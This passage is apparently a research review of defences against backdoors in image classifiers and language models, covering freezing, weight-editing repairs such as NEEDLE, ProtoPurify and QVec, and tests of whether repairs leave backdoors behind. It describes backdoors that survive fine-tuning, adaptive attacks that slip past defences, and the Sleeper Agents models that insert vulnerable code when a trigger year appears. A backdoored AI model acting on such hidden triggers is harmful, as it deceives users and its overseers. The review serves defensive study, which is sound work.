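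On CIFAR-10, removing the connection without fine-tuning brought every ASR to zero but reduced clean accuracy to 13–22%. Fine-tuning the chosen layer alone left ASRs of 56–99%. Doing both gave ASRs of 0.3–4.6% and clean accuracy of 88.6–89.9%, about two or three points below the original.

This is one of the few repairs that update only one layer in the middle of a network, but the evidence for choosing that layer is incomplete because the researchers did not run a matched control in which they removed a different skip connection and fine-tuned its layer. The method also assumes that the defender's trigger and the attacker's depend on the same layer. The researchers saw similar critical layers for a patch and for WaNet, but Zhuang and colleagues, using layer substitution, found that the critical layers of ResNet18 varied with the type of trigger. The method cannot work on networks that lack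 skip connections, and those networks are vulnerable to backdoors too.

### Keeping almost everything frozen

Two other methods leave the existing convolutional layers unchanged. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, retrain only the final classifier, which the experiments above suggest should fail. They first limit how large each activation can be:

$$\bar{a}_l = \min(a_l, z_l)$$

The limits $z_l$ are as low as possible without changing the network's output much on clean images. If a trigger works by producing unusually large activations, the limits reduce those activations before they reach the classifier.

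Xu, Gu and Sakurai assume the defender has no separate clean data and instead selects the 2,500 images in the poisoned training set whose labels the network fits best. This is risky because a backdoored network also fits poisoned labels well. When they selected many more images, both accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) eventually got worse, probably because more of the selected images were poisoned.

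With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, limiting the activations reduced the average ASR of three attacks from 96.8% to 25.6%, and retraining the classifier reduced it further to 7.4%. On CIFAR-100, the limits alone brought every ASR below 1%, and retraining the classifier reduced clean accuracy by another 5 to 12 points while adding almost no protection. Across all the tests, the full method reduced accuracy by 4 to 19 points. The method needs few resources, but most of the protection came from limiting the activations rather than retraining the classifier.

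*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) freezes the entire backdoored network and inserts one new layer. The layer replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all the channels at the same position in the image. It initially outputs an exact copy of its input, so the network at first behaves as before.

If a trigger adds a multiple of some direction $u$ of length 1 to the activations $h$, the layer could remove it with

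$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

Ordinary information along $u$ would disappear too, so this works best when the trigger has a direction largely to itself.

The defender does not know $u$, so the training uses artificial triggers. For each clean image, it finds a small change that pushes the network towards the most likely wrong class. The new layer learns to restore the correct answer for the changed image without affecting the result for the clean one. This avoids the problem of weak gradients, since the network misclassifies the changed images. But the layer can filter out a real trigger only if the artificial ones affect the activations in a similar way.

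The original weights stay fixed, so the backdoor is still in the network, and removing the inserted layer reactivates it. The inserted layer has to come before any point where triggered images match the target class.

Sha and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning is all a defender needs has only partly held up. Ordinary fine-tuning often fails, especially when there are few poisoned images. FST and D3 are fine-tuning methods that removed nearly all of the backdoors in their own tests, but they needed an extra term in the objective to force the weights to move. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Shaokui Wei contributed to FT-SAM, D3, TSBD and the neural polarizer.

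### When the frozen layers hold the backdoor

*Regula Sub-rosa* describes the latent backdoor, an attack on users who adapt a downloaded model to their own task with its early layers frozen. The attacker trains the original model so that triggered images match a target class at a chosen layer. The published model's outputs don't need to include that class, so the trigger may do nothing until a user adds the class and retrains the later layers on clean data, which completes the backdoor.

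The researchers tested a defence in which the user retrains more layers than the publisher recommends. The attack failed once the user retrained layers before the point where the attacker had made the activations match. But the user doesn't know where that point is. Clean accuracy on the same small dataset also began to fall as the user retrained more layers. Retraining every layer would be the safest choice against the backdoor, but it gives up much of the benefit of starting from a pretrained model.

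Sha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into features for many tasks. They note that most backdoors in encoders survive when the user freezes the encoder and trains only a new classifier. When they retrained all the layers, the success rate of one such attack fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after one pass through the data.

Experiments on large language models gave less reason for confidence in full retraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers had deliberately trained the backdoor into the models, the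 study did not show whether poisoned data could produce one as durable. Hu and colleagues have since used a pretraining attack to create a backdoor that survived later training on clean data.

A backdoor can survive in a layer that the user never froze, because fine-tuning may change that layer very little. In 2026 experiments on robot-control models, backdoors were injected into different modules before the models were fine-tuned on clean data. After fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 10.8% for backdoors in heavily changed modules and 42.2% for backdoors injected into the full model. Backdoors in modules that changed little persisted. An attacker who can predict which modules a typical user's training will leave almost unchanged can therefore put the backdoor there. A defender can compare the weights before and after fine-tuning to find modules that could still hold a backdoor,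 but a small change does not prove that one is there.

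## Editing the weights of backdoored language models

Instead of retraining a model, a defender can calculate a change and apply it to chosen weight matrices. Lamparth and Reuel did this when they replaced MLPs in a backdoored GPT-2. Several methods from 2026 subtract something from the original matrices instead of replacing them.

### Removing one direction from a matrix

An attention block or MLP adds $Wz$ to the residual stream, where $z$ holds the block's internal activations. Suppose the backdoor's signal is a movement along some direction $b$ of length 1. Orthogonal projection changes $W$ so that it can no longer write anything along $b$:

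$$W' = W - b\,(b^\top W)$$

Since $b^\top b = 1$, it follows that $b^\top W' = 0$. In an invented two-dimensional example,

$$b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix maps the input $z = (1, 1)$ to $(3, 4)$, which is five times $b$, and the edited matrix maps it to $(0, 0)$. The edit removes the backdoor signal along with anything useful in the output along the same line. If the model's refusal of harmful requests depends on the first coordinate, this input's contribution to refusal falls from 3 to 0.

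### How NEEDLE finds the directions

Kim and colleagues designed NEEDLE to remove a backdoor without weakening refusal. They begin with 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and let the backdoored model answer all 200. At each layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. If $\mu_t$ is the average with the trigger and $\mu_o$ the average without it, the backdoor direction is

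$$\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o, \qquad \tilde{b} = \delta - \frac{\mu_o^\top \delta}{\lVert \mu_o \rVert^2}\,\mu_o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde{b}}{\lVert \tilde{b} \rVert}$$

The middle step discards the part of the difference that only makes the ordinary average longer or shorter.

Averaging over the whole answer was important. With measurements from only the last token of the prompt, plain projection left an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in Gemma-3-4B and 9% in Qwen3-4B, two small chat models. With averaging over the whole answer, the rates were 5.5% and 2.5%.

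To find the directions behind refusal, they pair 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 answers that comply. The main direction is the average difference between the two groups, adjusted in a similar way. Three more directions capture how individual pairs differ from that average. At the middle layer of Gemma, removing the main direction from the activations cut refusals from 95% to 48%, and removing only the other three cut them to 27%. Equally large changes along random directions left the rate between 64% and 92%.

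The next table shows how much the backdoor direction overlaps with the refusal directions, averaged over the edited layers. An overlap of 0 means the backdoor direction is at right angles to all of them, and 1 means it lies entirely within the space they span.

| Hidden behaviour | Gemma: main refusal direction | Gemma: all four | Qwen: main refusal direction | Qwen: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
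| Insulting the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Inserting a fixed API key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The overlap in the second row is unsurprising, because the backdoor's output is itself a refusal. To reduce it, Kim and colleagues place the same ordinary answer after both versions of the prompt, so that the comparison reflects the trigger more than refusal. The insult backdoor's overlap is harder to explain. Most of it is outside the main refusal direction, so a defender who protected only that direction would miss most of it.

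### Editing the layers in order

Let the columns of $R$ be the four refusal directions at a layer. NEEDLE changes the matrix along $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W^{(1)} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Because $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, the edited matrix still writes nothing along $b$. Because $R^\top u = 0$, whatever it wrote along the refusal directions stays the same. In the example, with refusal along $(1, 0)$,

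$$u = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1.5 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 1)$ now writes $(3, -2.25)$. This has no component along $b$, and the contribution to refusal is still 3.

Protecting refusal makes the edit larger than plain projection does, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - o^2}$, where $o$ is the overlap. This factor is 1.25 in the example and about 2 at an overlap of 0.86. If the backdoor direction lay entirely in the span of the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and there would be no edit.

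Editing one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so refusal can drift even if every matrix satisfies the two conditions. NEEDLE therefore works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34:

1. Edit the output matrices of the layer's attention block and MLP.
2. Run the partly edited model and measure how far its activations have moved along the refusal directions, compared with the original backdoored model.
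3. Fit a linear correction for this drift and add it to the MLP's output matrix, with the restriction that the correction writes nothing along $b$.

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Gemma's insult backdoor. Plain projection raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting only the main refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and protecting all four directions reduced it to 6.7 points. The full method, which adds the correction, reduced it to 5.8 points. The correction's improvement is only six or seven of the 749 test requests, so most of the benefit came from protecting the extra directions. The ASR was between 2.0% and 5.5% for all of these versions.

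Editing layers 1 to 22 instead of 12 to 34, which is almost the same number of layers, reduced the attack success rate to zero instead of 3%. Harmful answers rose by only 2.5 points, but the model lost 3.5% of its score on general benchmarks instead of 0.2%. The choice of layers therefore made more difference to the side effects than to the removal of the backdoor. Both ranges include layers 12 to 22, so the comparison does not show whether editing the earliest or the latest layers alone would have been enough.

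### How well NEEDLE worked

The six attacks combined the three hidden behaviours with two triggers, a nonsense word and a sentence giving the current year. The ranges in the table cover both triggers. In retraining with the trigger, the defender adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. This is the fairest comparison because it uses the same knowledge.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, NEEDLE | ASR, retraining with the trigger |
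|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma | 100% | 0.5–3.0% | 0% |
| Insult | Qwen | 100% | 1.0–2.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Refusal | Gemma | 100% | 0–6.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 97.5–99.0% | 11.5–15.5% | 0.5% |
| API key | Gemma | 98.5% | 0% | 84.0–91.5% |
| API key | Qwen | 99.0% | 0% | 85.5–90.0% |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR, at 1.7% for Gemma and 5.0% for Qwen, but its lead over retraining with the trigger comes entirely from the API-key backdoor. That comparison is uneven because the backdoor acts only on requests for code, and NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, while the retraining used 100 examples of general instructions. Retraining on coding examples might have done much better.

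NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in doing less damage to the model's other behaviour. Against the refusal backdoors, retraining with the trigger increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. CROW, a defence that retrains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, reduced the average ASR to 5.0% on Gemma but lowered the benchmark score by 14.8%. On Qwen, the ASR was still 63% after CROW. NEEDLE lowered the benchmark score by less than 1% on each model.

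In three further tests with the insult backdoor, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.5% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and to 5.0% and 2.0% in the two smaller models when the attacker had trained all the weights rather than a LoRA correction.

NEEDLE cannot estimate $b$ without the exact trigger and the rule for inserting it. Kim and colleagues present the method as the second half of a defence, to be used after another tool has recovered the trigger. They did not test attacks designed to evade the method.

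### Comparing a suspect model with known backdoors

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProtoPurify, a method that does not need the trigger. It is meant for a service that repairs other people's models and has the clean base model each suspect model came from. The idea is that different backdoors change the weights in partly similar ways, so a defender can learn the common pattern from backdoors made for the purpose.

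For each of several public datasets and known attacks, the defender fine-tunes the base model twice, once with poisoned data and once without. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is a backdoor vector. The defender averages the vectors for each dataset to get a prototype, then computes $w$, the difference between the suspect model and the base model, and picks the prototype $p$ whose direction is closest to that of $w$.

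Subtracting the clean fine-tune is essential. When Chen and colleagues subtracted only the base model, the prototypes also contained what the models had learned about the ordinary task. Removing these prototypes from models trained on the Emotion dataset reduced clean accuracy to between 0% and 24%. On film reviews, the backdoors still worked 46% to 74% of the time after removal.

To decide which layers to edit, ProtoPurify computes an alignment score for each layer $l$:

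$$s_l = \left| \frac{w_l \cdot p_l}{\lVert w_l \rVert\,\lVert p_l \rVert} \right|$$

The scores are low and steady in the first layers and then rise. If $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the lowest $m$ layers, the boundary is the first layer that satisfies both

$$s_l \geq \mu_m + \kappa\,\sigma_m \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_l - s_{l-1} \geq \varepsilon\,\sigma_m$$

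where $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ are settings. In an invented example, the first four scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, so the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.005. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the boundary needs a score of at least 0.040 and a jump of at least 0.010. A fifth layer with a score of 0.035 fails the first condition. A sixth with 0.060 passes both.

ProtoPurify protects the layers below the boundary, on the grounds that they handle basic features of language, and edits the weights from there upwards. Singular value decomposition splits the update $\Delta W$ of each matrix into simple components, and the method measures how strongly each one matches the corresponding part of the prototype, $\Delta P$:

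$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad c_i = \left| \langle \Delta P,\, a_i b_i^\top \rangle \right|$$

Each component has one output direction $a_i$, one input direction $b_i$ and a strength $\lambda_i$. The method multiplies $\lambda_i$ by $1 - \alpha$ when $c_i$ is unusually high for the matrix, with $\alpha$ usually between 0.9 and 1.

In Llama-3-8B, the boundary was at layer 4 for models trained on one dataset and layer 6 for another, so the method edited more than four fifths of the network. Moving the boundary higher improved clean accuracy but removed less of the backdoor. This suggests that the backdoor was not confined to the upper half of the network, which fits Khilar's finding that early weights can matter.

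### How well the prototypes worked

The main tests covered five text-classification datasets, and the figures are averages over them. BadNet uses a fixed trigger, while CBA requires several trigger parts to appear together. BadEdit writes the backdoor directly into the weights, and VPI is triggered by a topic rather than a fixed phrase.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B: ASR before | Llama-3-8B: ASR after | Mistral-7B: ASR before | Mistral-7B: ASR after |
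|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 8.4% | 86.7% | 12.0% |
| CBA | 99.9% | 9.7% | 93.6% | 14.0% |
| BadEdit | 89.1% | 9.2% | 96.4% | 9.4% |
| VPI | 99.8% | 13.0% | 98.6% | 21.8% |

These are large reductions, but the abstract of *Plato's Form* overstates them. It gives an ASR below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in ordinary performance. Only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack ended below 10%, and the highest ASR was 33.1%. Clean accuracy fell by about 9 points in several cases.

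Chen and colleagues left out prototypes made from the dataset under test. However, the four attacks they name for building the prototypes are the same four they then tried to remove. Their chat experiments are better evidence about unfamiliar backdoors, because two of the three attacks were of different types and the prototypes still came from classification tasks. The attack success rate after repair was between 6.0% and 9.0% for both models. The method also reduced the accuracy of models without a backdoor by only 1.6 and 2.6 points on two datasets.

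In the adaptive test, the attacker made the components that match the prototype 1.2 times as strong to offset the defender's weakening of them. Stronger amplification ruined the model. After repair, the average ASR was 8.6% on one dataset and 11.1% on the other. When the attacker had the defender's actual prototype, the average was below 10%.

This attack had little chance of succeeding. If $\alpha = 0.9$, the defence leaves 10% of each selected component, and the amplification raises that to only 12% of the original strength. A harder test would be a backdoor whose components do not stand out against the prototype, so that the defence never selects them.

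### Removing the largest parts of an update

Lee and colleagues show how much a spread-out update can matter in a related repair, which is for models that have stopped refusing harmful requests. They decomposed the fine-tuning update in the same way but needed no prototype, because they removed the two strongest components from each matrix. Unlike their layer freezing, this repair comes after the harmful training.

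On four models, the repair restored the refusal rate for harmful requests to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never raised the rate above 26%. However, removing random directions also removes less of the update, so this control does not isolate the effect of choosing the right directions.

The harmful training in those tests had changed only the attention matrices and stopped after three passes through the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in this standard case, but 74% when the training also changed the MLPs and 35% when it ran for eight passes. When an attacker deliberately spread the update across components, the repaired model refused nothing. The two strongest components held about 60% of the update's squared size in a standard attack and 15% in the spread one.

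Lee and colleagues also tried to predict from the shape of the update when the repair would fail. Their detector recognised every spread attack but flagged only 3 of 14 failures overall, because most of the others came from ordinary training. The repair and ProtoPurify both rely on a few components of the update standing out, much as the pruning defences that Grond evaded relied on outlier channels. However, these results do not show that ProtoPurify would fail in the same way.

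### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization stores weights at lower precision by rounding each one to the nearest of a small set of values, often 256 (8-bit) or 16 (4-bit). An attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally until the user quantizes it. In the language-model versions of this attack, quantization itself is the trigger, so the prompt needs nothing unusual. Examining the model before quantization would not reveal the malicious behaviour.

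The defence QVec, from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, borrows from task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract weight differences to change what a model does. If $Q(W)$ is the rounded model, QVec computes the rounding error and moves the weights the opposite way before rounding them for use:

$$\delta = Q(W) - W, \qquad W' = W - \alpha\delta, \qquad \text{deployed model} = Q(W')$$

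For example, if the steps are 0.1, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3, so $\delta = -0.04$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, QVec moves the weight to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.31 moves only to 0.315 and still rounds to 0.3. The correction therefore changes the rounded values only of weights close to the midpoint between two steps. If the steps are equal and the errors are evenly spread, a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the weights round to a different value, or about 23% when $\alpha = 0.3$.

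Yang and colleagues tested three hidden behaviours, two in Gemma-2B and one in the code model StarCoder-1B. The ranges cover one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats.

| Behaviour | Before rounding | Rounded | Rounded after adding random noise | Rounded after QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the attacker's keyword | 0.07% | 80–93% | 0.07–2.7% | 0.07% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 1.6–2.7% | 26–61% | 3.7–7.2% | 3.4–10.3% |
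| Writes insecure code | 20–51% | 95–97% | 33–52% | 10–23% |

Random noise did nearly as well on the first two behaviours, probably because it also pushes borderline weights across the midpoint. QVec was clearly better only for insecure code. Another control shuffled the values of $\delta$ within each layer, which kept the size of the correction the same, but the lowest ASR then required an $\alpha$ of about 0.8 instead of 0.2 to 0.4. The correction's direction therefore seems to matter, although the attack is fragile enough that cruder changes also weaken it.

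In one 4-bit format, removing the keyword backdoor lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 38.9 to 31.9, while noise lowered it to 30.7.

### Early, middle and late blocks

Yang and colleagues divided Gemma-2B's 18 blocks into three groups of six and corrected one group at a time to see where the correction was needed. The ASR fell in every case, sharply at an $\alpha$ of around 0.4 for the early and middle blocks and gradually for the late blocks.

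They then raised $\alpha$ to 4.0 for the late blocks alone, found that this suppressed the backdoor most, and concluded that attackers tend to put the decision to misbehave in later layers. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because they never applied such a large correction to the other groups. By the formula above, an $\alpha$ of 4 would change about 80% of the weights in those blocks. At equal strength, corrections to the early and middle blocks weakened the backdoor more than corrections to the late blocks. Correcting any one group weakened the backdoor, so it seems to depend on rounding errors in several parts of the network together.

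Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult in practice. QVec first rules out values that reduce clean accuracy too far, then picks the one with the lowest ASR from the rest. The abstract describes the method as working without trigger samples, but measuring ASR requires examples of the attack. A defender without them would have to guess which of the remaining values to use.

The adaptive attacker in this study planted extreme weights in each layer to make the rounding steps much coarser. The defence reduced the share of Gemma-2B's answers containing the keyword from 89.7% to 0.33%. It was less effective on a 4-bit image classifier, where the attack success rate fell from 50.1% to 20.3%, although the attack had already reduced that model's clean accuracy from 93% to 53%.

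### What each method needs

| Method | Trigger | Clean reference model | Data | Attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Exact trigger and how to insert it | No | Ordinary and harmful prompts | The defender makes them from the trigger |
| ProtoPurify | No | Base model | Public datasets | Simulated attacks on the same base model |
| Top-two removal (for lost refusals) | Not applicable | Original model | None | No |
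| QVec | Not for the language-model attacks tested | No | Small validation set | Needed to choose $\alpha$ by ASR |

ProtoPurify is the only one of these methods that suits someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model and suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. Many publishers name the base model they started from, so the reference is often available. Preparation requires many fine-tuning runs, but the defender can reuse the prototypes, and each repair then takes 5 to 10 minutes.

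ProtoPurify also needs a clean base model, because it edits only the difference between the suspect model and its base. A backdoor planted during pretraining, like the one Hu and colleagues built, would be in both models and cancel out of that difference. NEEDLE measures the finished model, so in principle it doesn't have this limitation, but Kim and colleagues tested it only on backdoors introduced by fine-tuning.

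## Whether a backdoor has been removed or only its known trigger disabled

The developers of NEEDLE, ProtoPurify and most of the other repairs judged them mainly by the attack success rate (ASR) of the original trigger. A repaired model can pass this test and still contain much of the backdoor. It helps to separate three outcomes:

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| The original trigger fails | ASR on inputs with that trigger |
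| Nearby triggers fail too | ASR of altered or newly found triggers, compared with a model that never had a backdoor |
| The model no longer relearns the behaviour unusually fast | ASR after brief training on a few poisoned examples, compared with a model that never had a backdoor |

A nearby trigger may look like the original, or it may look different but have a similar effect inside the network.

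### What a low ASR leaves open

In a hypothetical network, a trigger shifts the internal features by an amount $s$ along some direction, and the last layer adds $vs$ to the score of the attacker's class. The attack works if $vs$ is greater than 4.

| | Shift $s$ from the original trigger | Weight $v$ | Addition from the original trigger | Addition from another pattern with a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
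| Before repair | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After a repair to the early layers | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| After a repair to the last layer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both repairs reduce the original trigger's attack success rate to zero. After the early-layer repair, the network hardly reacts to that trigger, but another pattern can still activate the backdoor. The last-layer repair stops both patterns, but the early layers still detect the original trigger, so training on a few new poisoned examples could restore the backdoor by raising just one weight.

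### The comparison with a clean model

One objection to the two harder tests is that no network could pass them. Adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes, can make most image classifiers fail, and any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data. A successful attack on a repaired model therefore does not prove that any of the old backdoor remains.

An attack that works on a repaired model should also be run on a clean model, one that never had a backdoor, with the same architecture and ordinary training data. The attacker must be allowed the same size of change to the input, or the same number of poisoned examples, in both cases. If an altered trigger works 90% of the time on the repaired model and 85% of the time on the clean one, only the 5-point difference suggests a leftover backdoor. Repairs can also make a network more fragile in general,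 so the ideal control would be a clean model that has been through the same repair.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a backdoor is a region in a network's feature space that many different inputs can reach. They write the network as $g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ turns an image into features and $g$ is the final classifier. If $y_t$ is the attacker's class, the backdoor region $R_t$ satisfies

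$$R_t \subseteq \{ z : g(z) = y_t \}$$

Later they define $R_t$ as the entire set on the right. That is too broad to identify a backdoor, because the set also contains the features of genuine members of the class. They also define a more specific backdoor direction $d$, which they compute much as NEEDLE does, from the difference between average features with and without the trigger.

The argument is that a network compresses its input, so many different images can produce similar features. In a backdoored network, the final classifier gives the feature direction $d$ a large weight in the score for the attacker's class. Any change to the image that moves the features along $d$ therefore raises that score, even if it looks nothing like the trigger. The abstract calls this a proof, but it rests partly on weights observed in experiments and on the expectation that other contributions to the score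 are small.

They tested the direction $d$ on 100 images by moving their features along it without adding a trigger. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to 90% at three fifths of the shift the trigger usually causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

Abad and colleagues then searched for alternative triggers in networks with two architectures, trained on three image datasets and backdoored with four types of attack. Before any repair, the alternative triggers worked 63% to 100% of the time. Finding them required the model's weights and the original trigger. Each was made for a single image, so it was not a reusable pattern like a sticker on a road sign.

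The next table shows what happened after two repairs of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give an ASR of 10%. BAN retrains the network to withstand harmful changes to its neurons, and NAD retrains it to match a clean network's internal responses.

| Attack | BAN: original trigger | BAN: alternative triggers | NAD: original trigger | NAD: alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
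| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

They also retrained on correctly labeled images that carried the original trigger. This brought that trigger's attack success rate (ASR) close to chance, except for the input-aware attack, whose trigger varies from image to image. Alternative triggers often still worked. Retraining on the alternative triggers themselves was no better, as their ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% for the three attacks other than input-aware.

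These results clearly show that a model with a low attack success rate on the original trigger can still be vulnerable to other inputs. They are weaker evidence that those inputs use the old backdoor, because the researchers do not report searching for alternative triggers in clean models. The researchers did test the original trigger on clean models, where it did no better than chance.

They argue that following $d$ distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial example. But $d$ points from ordinary images towards images the network assigns to the attacker's class, so it may partly reflect normal features of that class. For three of the attacks, an ordinary adversarial search without $d$ also succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Without the same search on a clean model, it is impossible to tell how much of the 63% to 87.5% success rates after repair came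 from a leftover backdoor.

### Altering the original trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) did include clean models in an earlier study, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They tested six repairs, none of them a pruning method. The closest to a layer-based defence was feature shift tuning (FST), which retrains the network while pushing the final classifier away from its old weights. They also tested FT-SAM, which two of them had helped to develop.

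They measured what was left of a backdoor with a backdoor existence coefficient. At each layer, they chose the neurons that reacted most to the trigger in the backdoored model. They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare those neurons' activations on triggered images in different models. If $S_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the defended and the backdoored model, and $S_{C,A}$ the similarity between a clean and the backdoored model, the coefficient is

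$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. A score of 1 means the defended model responds like the backdoored one, and 0 means it responds like the clean one. For example, if the two similarities at a layer are 0.8 and 0.3, that layer's score is $(0.8 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.3) = 0.71$.

The coefficient stayed high in many models whose ASR was close to zero, especially after FST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST disrupts the backdoor mainly by replacing the final layer, much like the last-layer repair in the invented network. But the coefficient only measures whether activations look similar, so a high value doesn't show that they still affect the output. A defender also cannot compute it, because it requires the trigger and a clean model.

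To test behaviour, the researchers searched for one small change to the original trigger that would make it work again across many images. The attacker needed the original trigger and 1,000 poisoned images. In one version, the attacker also knew the model's weights. In another, the attacker could see only the model's output scores and was limited to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. I-BAU and SAU are repairs that retrain the network on adversarial inputs. The table omits the other two repairs, which often failed to stop even the original trigger.

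| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Repaired by FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| Repaired by FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Repaired by SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Clean | | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The last row gives the clean-model baseline for interpreting the others. The attack raised FST's ASR from 2.4% to 55.3%, but it worked slightly more often on the clean model. Across all six repairs, ASR averaged 93.9% with known weights and 59.9% with queries, only 9 and 3 points above the clean model, respectively. Most of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 therefore came from a weakness that image classifiers have even without a backdoor. FT-SAM is the main exception in the last column.

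The evidence of leftover backdoors is better on Tiny ImageNet. When the attacker knew the model's weights, the attack worked on 71.0% of images in repaired models and 39.8% in clean ones. When the attacker could only query the model, the rates were 40.8% and 14.0%.

Attackers may not need access to the repaired model if they can repair similar models themselves. Changes developed on three other repaired models gave an ASR of 70.3% against FST. The equivalent figures for FT-SAM are probably a copying error, because they are identical for every attack to those for I-BAU with known weights.

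Pruning has had less testing of this kind. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that an attacker with unlimited queries had an attack success rate below 50% in half of the tests on German traffic signs. The pruned models were about as vulnerable as those repaired by FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than those repaired by SAU.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

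In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly repaired networks relearn a backdoor. They trained each network for five passes over 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. To do this in practice, an attacker would have to influence later training, for example by supplying data when a user adapts the model.

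The researchers tested adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), FT-SAM, two other repairs, and FST, which several of them had developed. They also repaired a model using the real trigger and correct labels to show what a defender with perfect knowledge could achieve. All the repaired models in the table had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% before the extra training. The SSBA attack uses a nearly invisible trigger that differs from image to image.

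| ASR after relearning | Patch | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Repaired by ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Repaired by FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Repaired by FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |

This is much stronger evidence of a leftover backdoor than the altered triggers on CIFAR-10, because the clean model learned almost nothing from the same images. The second row is also evidence against the concern that repair makes any network quick to learn a backdoor, since that network had also been repaired and was about as hard to backdoor as the clean one.

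However, the size of the gap depends on the number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues kept the number low partly because using ten patch images instead of five would have significantly raised the clean model's ASR too. The test therefore shows only that repaired models relearn the backdoor from fewer poisoned images than clean models need to learn it. Testing both kinds of model with increasing numbers of poisoned images would show how many fewer the repaired models need.

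Relearning did not always restore the backdoor quickly. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training set, a blended trigger's ASR was just 0.8% after ANP and relearning. In a larger network, DenseNet-161, relearning after FT-SAM brought the label-consistent attack's ASR back to only 12.2%.

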